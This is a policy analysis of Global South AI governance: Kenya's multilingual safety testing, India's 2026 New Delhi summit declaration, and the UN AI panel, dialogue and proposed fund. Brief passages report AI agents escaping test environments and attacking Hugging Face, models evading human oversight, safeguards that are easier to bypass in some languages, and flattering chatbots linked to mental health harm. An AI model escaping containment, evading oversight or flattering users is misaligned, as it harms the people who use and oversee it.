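According to the International Science Council (2026), Kenya has no dedicated AI law, and most money for its AI research comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. A testing team that depended on this money would be in an awkward position if it had to publish bad results about a donor's model. Kenya's national strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims to turn the country from a consumer of AI into a net exporter.

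The joint tests did not give Kenya early access to any model. Both models in the second test were already public. Seah and colleagues do not name the models in the third, but they describe one as having closed weights, meaning that outsiders can use it but not download it. An institute can test such a model as an ordinary customer once it is on sale.

In September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic to cooperate on responsible AI and research. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) does not say whether Kenya will see models before release. Early access matters because a lab can still delay or retrain an unreleased model, whereas tests after release find problems that users may already have encountered.

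India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 as a planned hub linked to university research groups. Little is public about its staff, budget or access to models. India does not belong to the international network, so officials from other governments organised the network's safety tests in two of India's largest languages, Telugu and, in the third exercise, Hindi.

Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission said in New Delhi in February 2026 that India has 22 official languages but "we don't have specific linguistic benchmarks" for them. He said the existing expertise was in a few institutions, including the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and Microsoft's research arm.

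### A research network without governments

Singh was speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research and civil society organisations. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, a centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who leads Digital Futures Lab, argued for the network on the grounds that many Global South countries are unlikely to have a safety institute soon and that local organisations see harms that laboratory tests miss.

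Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for the network's first year. One will build multilingual benchmarks, and another will develop better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs. A third will classify gender-related harms so that people can report incidents consistently. The fourth will test health information systems, and the fifth will write guidelines for governments that buy AI.

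Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such work could catch. In some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken says something that translates as "thrown away water", and a health chatbot that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. Testing the chatbot with harmful requests translated from English would not reveal this problem, because the woman is not asking for anything harmful. Chenai Chair, who directs the African language hub of the research community Masakhane, said the hub was working on about 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

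Thigo called the new network "timely but also late", and noted that Kenya was the only Global South member of the governments' network (he does not count Singapore). Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried that several AI safety networks were starting at once, and asked them to coordinate. Small teams like Kenya's could easily spend their time on meetings with all of them.

### Who uses the results

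*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, cites the joint test and accepts that safety training can weaken in other languages. CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, so the labs are treating language as relevant to the most serious risks.

There is no public evidence that a developer has retrained a model because of the joint tests. The studies of African languages from August and October 2026 still found large gaps, although they do not show how the latest models behave. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant offered an explanation at the New Delhi launch: "there is no penalty of not being safe". Developers had agreed that week to work on multilingual benchmarks, but the commitment was voluntary.

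The second test has been less useful to governments than it could have been, because Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model got which score. In Swahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry choosing a chatbot for its health service would want to know which was safer, but it cannot find out from the report that Kenya helped to write. The nine participants probably would not have agreed to the test without anonymity, which suits an exercise meant to improve methods. Anonymity also removes the commercial pressure that a named bad result would create.

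The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, published a brief on capacity building in November 2026. As summarised by the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found large performance gaps in many under-represented languages, and safety protections that are easier to bypass in some of them. It recommended no single path and noted that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. Tests developed with native speakers let a country check for itself how a system performs. A UN report carried by allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), described models as "far worse" across languages from Africa to the Caribbean, where many people speak creoles.

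The panel's advice is affordable, at least for testing chatbots. The full list in the second test had 699 prompts, so two models produce 1,398 answers in each language. If a checker needs five minutes for each answer, one language takes about 117 hours, or three working weeks. Two checkers for each of the 58 African languages that Azime and colleagues ranked above their lowest category would need

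58 × 2 × 117 ≈ 13,600 hours

or between seven and eight years of one person's work. At $40,000 a year that comes to about $300,000, before the cost of translation. The bill returns with each new pair of models, and Microsoft's Natasha Crampton made the same point in New Delhi when she asked how careful local testing could become continuous across thousands of languages. Even ten such rounds a year would cost a tiny fraction of what the large developers spend on data centres.

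In the joint tests, each institute supplied its own checkers, so the participating governments or their donors paid for them, and the developers received the findings free. Kenya's leverage is limited because the labs could hire Swahili speakers themselves. But Kenya has a stronger reason to join these tests than to join most AI safety agreements. Kenyans benefit from safer models in English whether or not their government signs anything. But nobody else has much reason to check models in Kikuyu or Dholuo, two Kenyan languages that the joint tests have not covered, so the safety of people who speak them depends far more on what Kenya does.

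A much larger effort on languages may soon change the models themselves. In September 2026, 60 organisations set a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI in their own language and voice, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation signed, as did Masakhane, Senegal's digital ministry and the Ethiopian AI institute. The signatories say in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* that they need to set benchmarks "and ensure model-makers use them", which goes further than anything the institutes' network has asked of developers. They have given themselves a year to work out the governance.

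If the signatories succeed, models will understand Yoruba far better than they do now, and the accidental safety that comes from not understanding it will disappear. The signatories promise to reach people safely, but they describe this mainly in terms of privacy, consent and control over data. The same benchmarks would also need to test for harmful answers. Governments could require this testing when they buy AI for clinics and schools, which is the purpose of the Global South network's procurement guidelines. To win a contract, a supplier would then have to pay for the Swahili test, and it would have a reason to fix any problems it found.

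## India's summit and the New Delhi Declaration, February 2026

India hosted the fourth AI summit, the first in the series to take place in the Global South, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, and the public could also attend. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000 to 600,000 people.

The earlier summits had gradually shifted their focus from catastrophic risk towards access, and India's summit completed that shift. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi Declaration. The New Delhi Declaration also does not contain the words "risk" or "frontier".

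### What India wanted as host

The Indian government wants India to be a developed nation by 2047. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) connects that goal with the summit's theme of "AI for All", which meant using AI to improve farming, health care, schools, banking and public services. India already runs huge national systems for digital identity and payments, and its policymakers wanted AI to build on them.

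Officials want India to produce AI as well as use it. Two of them argued that wider access to compute and data would turn developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers", according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*. India generates almost 20 per cent of the world's data but has only about 3 per cent of its data centre capacity.

Hosting also mattered for India's status, because it let the country present itself as the leader of a third way between the American and Chinese approaches to AI. India's consul general in Shanghai, Pratik Mathur, told Chinese readers that the summit was "a statement of strategic intent", according to The Tribune's *India emerging as global AI system-builder*.

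India didn't have to give up on safety to do any of this, and it didn't entirely. One of the summit's working groups, "Safe and Trusted AI", proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing AI systems in the Global South. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose, so the word "safety" seems to have been dropped. India was talking about safety again by July, when a minister told a UN meeting in Geneva that the country wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy (IANS, *India remains committed to shape safe AI future*, 2026). The most likely explanation is that India left the word out to win signatures.

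### Seven pillars and almost no commitments

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the full text with the list of endorsers. The text has seven pillars, which the summit's organisers called chakras. In most of them, governments recognise that something is important, then "take note of" a voluntary project. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means neither approving nor rejecting it.

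| Pillar | Project | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "recognize the importance" of affordable access |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note of" the project |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons | "recognize the importance of security" |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "recognize" that fewer barriers "can promote" research |
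| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "recognize the importance of collaborations" |
| Human capital | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | "encouraging" joint work on skills |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook | The principles "would guide us" |

The first six pillars contain only aspirations. The seventh comes closest to a commitment, because governments expect a set of principles to guide them, but they owe this to nobody in particular. The only other promises, in the preamble and the conclusion, are that the signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity and "remain committed" to advancing their shared aspirations.

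The New Delhi Declaration calls for affordable access for "all countries" and does not mention developing countries by name. In Paris a year earlier, governments had at least stressed the need and urgency of helping them. The first summit in the Global South therefore produced a weaker text on assistance than the French summit had.

The signatories agree that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. Security usually means protecting a system from attackers and misuse, while safety also covers harm that a system causes by itself, such as when models evade human oversight, a risk the Seoul ministers included in their statement. The New Delhi text does not mention that kind of harm,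 testing before release or incident reporting.

National sovereignty appears once in the declaration, in the preamble, where governments promise to build their shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". They did not define the term, which was convenient because delegations meant different things by it. Many meant relying less on foreign technology companies. The American delegation meant buying the best technology available, and it considered American technology the best.

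### Why Washington and Beijing both signed

The United States had refused to sign in Paris, and its objections to international rules had not softened. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office and led the American delegation, told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

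The New Delhi text contained little for him to reject. It created no international body or rules, and it used the word "voluntary" ten times. It also left out the Paris statement's concern about market concentration. Brookings concluded that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

The United States also benefits from wider access to AI because it sells the technology. According to Kratsios, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He came to New Delhi to promote a programme for exporting American chips, cloud services and models. The United States had reasons to please India, too. The two governments signed a separate declaration on AI that week, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter China.

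China played a less visible role at the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. TIME described the country as "all but absent", though Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke and promised Chinese support for AI development in the Global South. Liang Zheng, a Chinese academic, sat on the working group on resilience and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua University institute where Liang is vice dean. The declaration contained no requests or requirements for Chinese developers, and its favourable mention of open-source applications suits companies that give away many of their models.

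Both powers gave up almost nothing by signing, as with most declarations. They may not have had to argue much over the wording in New Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft dated 10 February, six days before the summit opened, and it is almost identical to the final text. India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

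### How many signed

Published totals differ because governments kept joining after the summit, and because some reports include the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries.

| Date in 2026 | Countries | Countries and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | 86 | 88 |
| 23 February | 87 | 89 |
| 24 February | 89 | 91 |
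| Final official list | 90 | 92 |

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained the first row, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. The total of 89 appeared in MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by the following day, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Later accounts often treat the combined total of countries and organisations as a number of countries. Singh and colleagues also add the two organisations to the 92, which already includes them.

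About half of the 90 countries belong to the Global South. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* gives the shares as 75 per cent from the Global South and 35 per cent from the North, but these add up to 110 per cent, so at least one is wrong. Twelve African states signed, up from seven in Paris, and the new signatories included Egypt, Ethiopia and Tanzania. Nigeria and South Africa, which signed in Paris, are not on the list, and neither are Pakistan and Türkiye. The list gives no reasons, so these countries may have objected, or their ministries may have been slow to act.

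That September, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, adopted a separate New Delhi Declaration that covers much more than AI (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*).

### The investment was mostly for India

Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years, according to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The companies' own pledges cover much longer periods. Reliance Industries promised $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035. If Reliance spreads its money evenly over seven years and Adani over ten, the first two years will bring

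2 × (110/7 + 100/10) ≈ $51 billion

or about a quarter of the minister's figure. The rest would have to come from other investors or from faster spending.

Rediff's *AI Summit* (2026) put the named pledges at $240 billion. Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion of that, so at most an eighth came from anyone else, including all the foreign companies. The total is therefore mainly a plan by two Indian conglomerates to build data centres in their own country. Microsoft made the only very large pledge that extended beyond India. According to Nolan, the company expects its investment in the Global South to reach $50 billion by 2030, after committing $17.5 billion to India in 2025.

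These investments could give Indian researchers and companies much better access to compute, but they also have local drawbacks. India expects its data centre capacity to grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts in 2030. Most existing sites are in cities short of water, such as Chennai and Bengaluru, and Singh and colleagues point out that developers do not have to do a comprehensive environmental assessment. A government that wants the investment may be reluctant to require one.

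### Playbooks, platforms and promises from companies

The voluntary initiatives, the second kind of gain, are open to every country. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes access to the basic resources for building AI, but only 25 countries and organisations had endorsed it by the end of April 2026. The declaration's other signatories had taken note of it without endorsing it.

The Global AI Impact Commons is a public collection of AI projects that have worked, with the money, staff and partners each one needed. It opened with more than 80 examples from over 30 countries. One is Adalat AI, a system for courtrooms in India. Its developers are now testing it in African countries, where a shared common-law tradition makes it easier to adapt. A justice ministry with a small budget could learn from that entry what a similar project would require.

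The Commons could easily become outdated, though. Singh and colleagues wrote that it needed continuous curation, a permanent institution and stable funding. They also wanted it to include failed projects, because successes alone don't show people what to avoid. Carnegie India's doubts about the project are somewhat credible because it had advised the working group that created the Commons.

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. Under the second commitment, the companies that profit from the models would take on some of the work that Kenya's checkers have done. Sixteen companies had made commitments on the safety of frontier models in Seoul, but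 TIME noted that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' work on risk.

In May 2026 the South Centre, a Geneva think tank run by developing countries' governments, said companies should report through the Hiroshima AI Process so that outsiders could check their progress. The Process is a disclosure scheme that began with the G7 group of rich democracies. It is voluntary, so a company that does nothing can also decline to report.

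### Very little public money for other countries

The declaration does not mention a sum of money for any country. At the summit, António Guterres asked donors for a $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries. India proposed Maitri, a platform for countries to share access to AI resources, and described it alongside its own public stock of more than 38,000 AI chips. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) lists Maitri as a proposal, without a budget.

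The United States came closest to offering new public money. Kratsios said developing countries faced two extra barriers, finance and a shortage of technical skill. He announced a new World Bank fund and AI programmes at four American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation. A "Tech Prosperity Corps" within the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help countries use AI systems.

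He gave no total, and the finance was for countries importing American technology. It could still help a government that already wants to buy American systems. But as with climate loans, the aid is worth less than the amount lent, and part of the benefit goes to the lender's own exporters.

The Bletchley safety summit, by comparison, came with an aid programme for Africa worth about $100 million. Paris produced a $400 million investment in Current AI, a public-interest initiative, according to Research ICT Africa. Taking safety out of the New Delhi Declaration did not bring in more public money. This is some evidence against the expectation that money will follow once governments stop talking about risk, but one summit can't settle whether concern about safety crowds out development aid.

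India has continued to gain. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries, including the United States, to secure the critical minerals, chip design and energy networks that AI depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The deal followed from India's entry into Pax Silica in February. India's market and engineers would probably have made it a desirable partner even if it hadn't hosted the summit, but the summit gave the Indian and US governments an occasion to settle terms.

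### Is a text that everyone signs worth more?

Critics and defenders largely agree that the declaration is generic. They disagree about what its long list of signatures means.

In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila, Sharma (2026) argues that the declaration's achievement is the range of parties that endorsed it. They include the United States, China and the EU, as well as two pairs of enemies, Israel and Iran, and Russia and Ukraine. Sharma accepts that the language is broad because so many parties had to agree, but thinks their agreement matters more than usual when a few labs have become so powerful. Singh and colleagues add that a country from the Global South has now set the terms of a major negotiation on technology, and that later hosts will find this hard to reverse.

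Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. Kak told AFP that American support, after the US refusal in Paris, revealed an "AI-industry approved" agenda. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

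The best argument for the declaration is that a stricter text without the United States would not bind the country with the most frontier labs. But a text that has no requirements for labs doesn't restrain them either, however many governments sign it. Broad agreement on a more substantive text has also been possible before, since the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a warning of catastrophic harm. The main change since then was in the American government, and with that government in office, India may have got the most it could.

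Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, credit India with opening the summit to the public but argue that companies set much of the tone. Organisers put the only all-women panel, whose speakers criticised the industry, in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit also overlapped with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

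Alanoca and Okolo also argue that "sovereignty" becomes a marketing term if a government builds essential services on a closed model it cannot inspect. Kratsios had offered the opposite assurance about American infrastructure: "They build it; it's yours." Whether that is true depends on who can switch the system off. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, told the summit that every organisation running AI needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch sells an alternative to American models, but his point also applies to a hospital in Dhaka or Nairobi whose software runs on a foreign company's servers.

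Research ICT Africa, a South African policy institute, called the declaration's governance commitments "operationally thin". Governments wrote about democratising AI without explaining how to close gaps in compute, infrastructure or capital, and middle powers formed no new coalition. The institute wants safety to stay on the agenda and to cover harms that people in its region already face, such as targeted hate and election interference. It also wants developers to be accountable for a system after its release as well as during its design. India's replacement of "safety" with "impact" meets neither request.

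The South Centre was more positive. In a brief, it praised the summit for putting developing countries' priorities at the centre and said the spread of AI forums with overlapping agendas had pushed those priorities aside elsewhere. It recommended carrying the New Delhi outcomes into the United Nations through the UN's scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them with binding ones.

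Both proposals would make it harder to keep the United States as a signatory. It could sign because nothing in the declaration led to binding rules, and in New Delhi Kratsios criticised the UN dialogue by name for its "general atmosphere of fear". The same difficulty applies to any step that would make the text more useful to countries without labs, whether a budget, a UN mandate or a legal duty.

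## The United Nations panel, dialogue and proposed capacity fund

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The South Centre hoped to carry India's work forward through both. Developing countries tend to prefer the Assembly to the summits because each of the 193 member states has one vote and most of them are developing countries. The G-77 has 134 members, or 69 per cent of the Assembly, so if they all voted together they could pass any resolution, even on the "important questions" for which the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority.

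Tony Oweke negotiated on AI for the G-77 before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke describes developing countries' preference for the UN as partly defensive. They took negotiations on taxing multinational companies there because they thought the OECD's rules unfair, and indebted countries set up a borrowers' platform there to counter a system that creditors had shaped. Both groups were trying to correct existing arrangements, but with AI they hope to be present before the rules are settled. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly in September 2026 that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape".

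### Three resolutions, none of them opposed

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. The US-led resolution, adopted on 21 March, was the Assembly's first devoted to AI and had more than 120 co-sponsors. In it, governments agreed that human rights apply throughout an AI system's life, urged one another not to use systems that violate human rights law, and called for cooperation to give developing countries access to the technology. The Chinese resolution, adopted on 1 July, dealt with AI capacity building for developing countries and had more than 140 co-sponsors. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that no country opposed either one. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 must have co-sponsored both, without having to choose between the two powers.

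That September, world leaders agreed in the Global Digital Compact to set up the panel and the dialogue, and left their design to later talks. Costa Rica and Spain chaired the talks, and Kenya negotiated for the G-77 for eight months. The Assembly adopted the result on 26 August 2025 without a vote.

The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, though it could have demanded one. The same morning, it demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

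### What the G-77 won in the drafts

The method for choosing the scientists changed several times. In the first draft, from March 2025, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee the panel's work, and the Assembly would have elected a separate advisory committee of 40, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The May draft had a single panel of 40 and a selection committee of 20. Governments would choose half the committee and the Secretary-General the other half. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights group, objected in June that leaving the choice entirely to states would undermine inclusion. Later that month the negotiators limited each nationality to two members and excluded military AI from the whole process, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on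 AI*.

The published drafts do not show who proposed each change, so the best available test of the G-77's influence is to compare what it asked for in its 2025 statements with what governments adopted in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| The G-77's request | The resolution |
|---|---|
| Link the panel to the dialogue | The panel presents its annual report at the dialogue |
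| A dedicated UN office | Staff support "within existing resources" |
| Robust capacity building | A topic for discussion; UN agencies "encouraged" to help with the resources they have |
| A real part in nominations | "Due consideration" for candidates whom governments nominate |
| A clear outcome from the dialogue | A summary by the co-chairs, then consultations on "common understandings" |
| Continuity | The Assembly may decide on renewal in 2027–28 |

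The G-77 got the link it wanted, but the resolution came with no new money. The group's largest loss was probably the outcome of the dialogue. In the fourth revision, published on 17 July (United Nations, 2025), governments were still to negotiate a declaration on their priorities. Within six weeks, "consultations" had replaced the negotiations and "common understandings" had replaced the declaration. On the day of adoption, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (2025), warned other governments not to mistake the group's flexibility for a willingness to compromise on core priorities. The group then joined the consensus. It had enough votes to insist on a declaration, but most likely preferred keeping the countries with labs in the process to getting a stronger text without them.

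### Choosing 40 experts

The consensus lasted less than six months, until the United States called for a recorded vote on the 40 names Guterres recommended in February 2026. The Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The other 72 members did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for the G-77, regretted that a vote had been called.

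Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that more than 2,600 people had applied to join the panel. Members serve for three years, do not represent their governments, and must declare conflicts of interest. Since no nationality can have more than two members, the United States and China hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. The panel estimates that the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

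The panel's members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists, among others, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has one of the smallest populations in the UN. Nationality is an imperfect measure of balance, since Dieng and Ottley have both taught at American universities. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the series of scientific reports that began at Bletchley, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

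The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a full one is due in 2027. Its main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do (United Nations, 2026). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The capacity of AI agents to handle software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between severe mental health problems and chatbots that flatter their users. It concluded that the divide between countries depends on whether they can influence how AI develops, as well as on whether they can use it.

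A yearly report is slow for a technology moving at that speed. Capacity grows about 3.3-fold in the year between two reports if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. The panel partly makes up for this with short briefs. In September 2026 it published one on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments that July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and in November it published another on capacity building.

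The Assembly told the panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. A government without a lab could still cite the panel's findings, as the island states cited the UN's expert review of the 2°C limit, but it would need somebody to negotiate with.

### Geneva, July 2026

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. In their summary, they reported delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more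 than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more countries attended than the 28 at Bletchley.

Guterres made a larger claim in November, saying that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reported. Taken literally, this can't be right. If 111 of the UN's 193 members were new to the subject, at most 82 had discussed it before, but 90 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier. He may have meant smaller forums, such as the G7's, since his figure is close to the UN's count of 118 countries that belonged to none of seven such initiatives. If so, the figure supports the main argument for the Dialogue, that most governments had no part in the forums where others were drafting principles.

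The co-chairs spent six months collecting views beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions, over half from Asia and Africa. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups, including civil society and industry, put safety first. Submissions were voluntary, so they aren't a representative sample, but the ranking fits what ministers from developing countries had said since Bletchley.

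In Geneva, governments asked for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The South Centre wanted financing behind the promises and a way to measure progress. The co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI offers great benefits if governments weigh them against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
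- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries gain, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so nobody had to vote on these points, and the summary doesn't commit any government to anything. The second point is closest to the G-77's position, but it includes no sum or donor.

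The disagreements were clearer in the delegations' statements. The American representative, a White House adviser rather than a minister, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Commission's representative warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible scientific baseline. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), of Digital Futures Lab in India, argued that most of the governments treated wider access to AI as desirable in itself, and so avoided asking who profits from it and whether it helps development. They also found that participants rarely identified who was responsible for the harms they discussed.

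### A fund with no money in it

The UN's proposed fund for AI capacity building is meant to supply the money that all of these texts lack. An advisory body to Guterres recommended a global fund in 2024, alongside the panel and the dialogue, and the Assembly has since created the panel and the dialogue. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He said this was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's yearly revenue, according to the United Nations text of his speech.

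In Geneva in July, Guterres included the fund among several new initiatives and said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, backed it in September. The fund was still a proposal on 23 November, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. There is no public record of any government or company pledging money to it, and nothing has been paid in.

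The proposed $3 billion fund is small compared with the industry's spending but large compared with what poor countries have. The $750 billion that five American companies plan to spend in 2026 amounts to $3 billion every day and a half. The fund would come to about $22 million per country if it were divided equally among the G-77's 134 members. But Mills reports that Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says researchers and developers across Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 specialised AI chips. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 for an Nvidia H100, a tenth of the fund would buy some 9,600, not counting the cost of power and buildings.

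Guterres set out ways to raise money in a 2025 report on voluntary financing, which Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises. One is a bond. Donors promise yearly payments, the fund borrows against those promises, and recipients get the money sooner. If donors promised $300 million a year for ten years and the fund borrowed at 4 per cent, it could raise

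300 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) / 0.04 ≈ $2,430 million

at once, and would pay about $570 million in interest over the decade. That could suit AI, where equipment dates quickly, but lenders would want to know that the donors' parliaments could not cancel the payments.

Another option is debt relief, in which a creditor cancels part of what a country owes if the country spends an agreed amount on AI capacity. The debtor gains less than it appears to if the creditor never expected to be repaid. Counting support at face value distorts climate finance in the same way. The report also suggests working with development banks and paying grants only when recipients reach agreed results. Such grants would reassure donors, but they favour countries that already have the staff to meet targets and document the results.

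Governments have not settled who would run the fund. If votes were allocated mainly by contribution, as they are at the World Bank, developing countries would not have the majority they hold in the General Assembly. If the Assembly chose the board, donors might give less. The fund has no donors yet, so developing countries and potential donors have not had to bargain over this.

A cheaper project has moved faster. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres to share expertise through a UN network on AI capacity building. A country can nominate a centre it already has, so joining is weak evidence of how much help that country will provide.

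### Votes without a hold on the labs

Critics of the UN process argue that it gives developing countries votes over a technology that none of them controls. Aneja and Gupta write that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments or hold powerful actors to account. Before either the Panel or the Dialogue had met, Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) argued that governments had designed them to coordinate on some issues and avoid others, above all military AI, even though the same system can often serve both civilian and military purposes.

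In September 2026 US official Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The usual reply to critics is that no other forum includes everyone. This is true, but it addresses legitimacy, and their complaint is about power. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) adds that the breadth that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it harder for members to agree on anything of substance.

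The smaller forums have not controlled the labs either. The summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi imposed no binding duty on any developer. A government that focuses on the UN is therefore not giving up an effective alternative, though it may be using scarce diplomats on a process that does no better.

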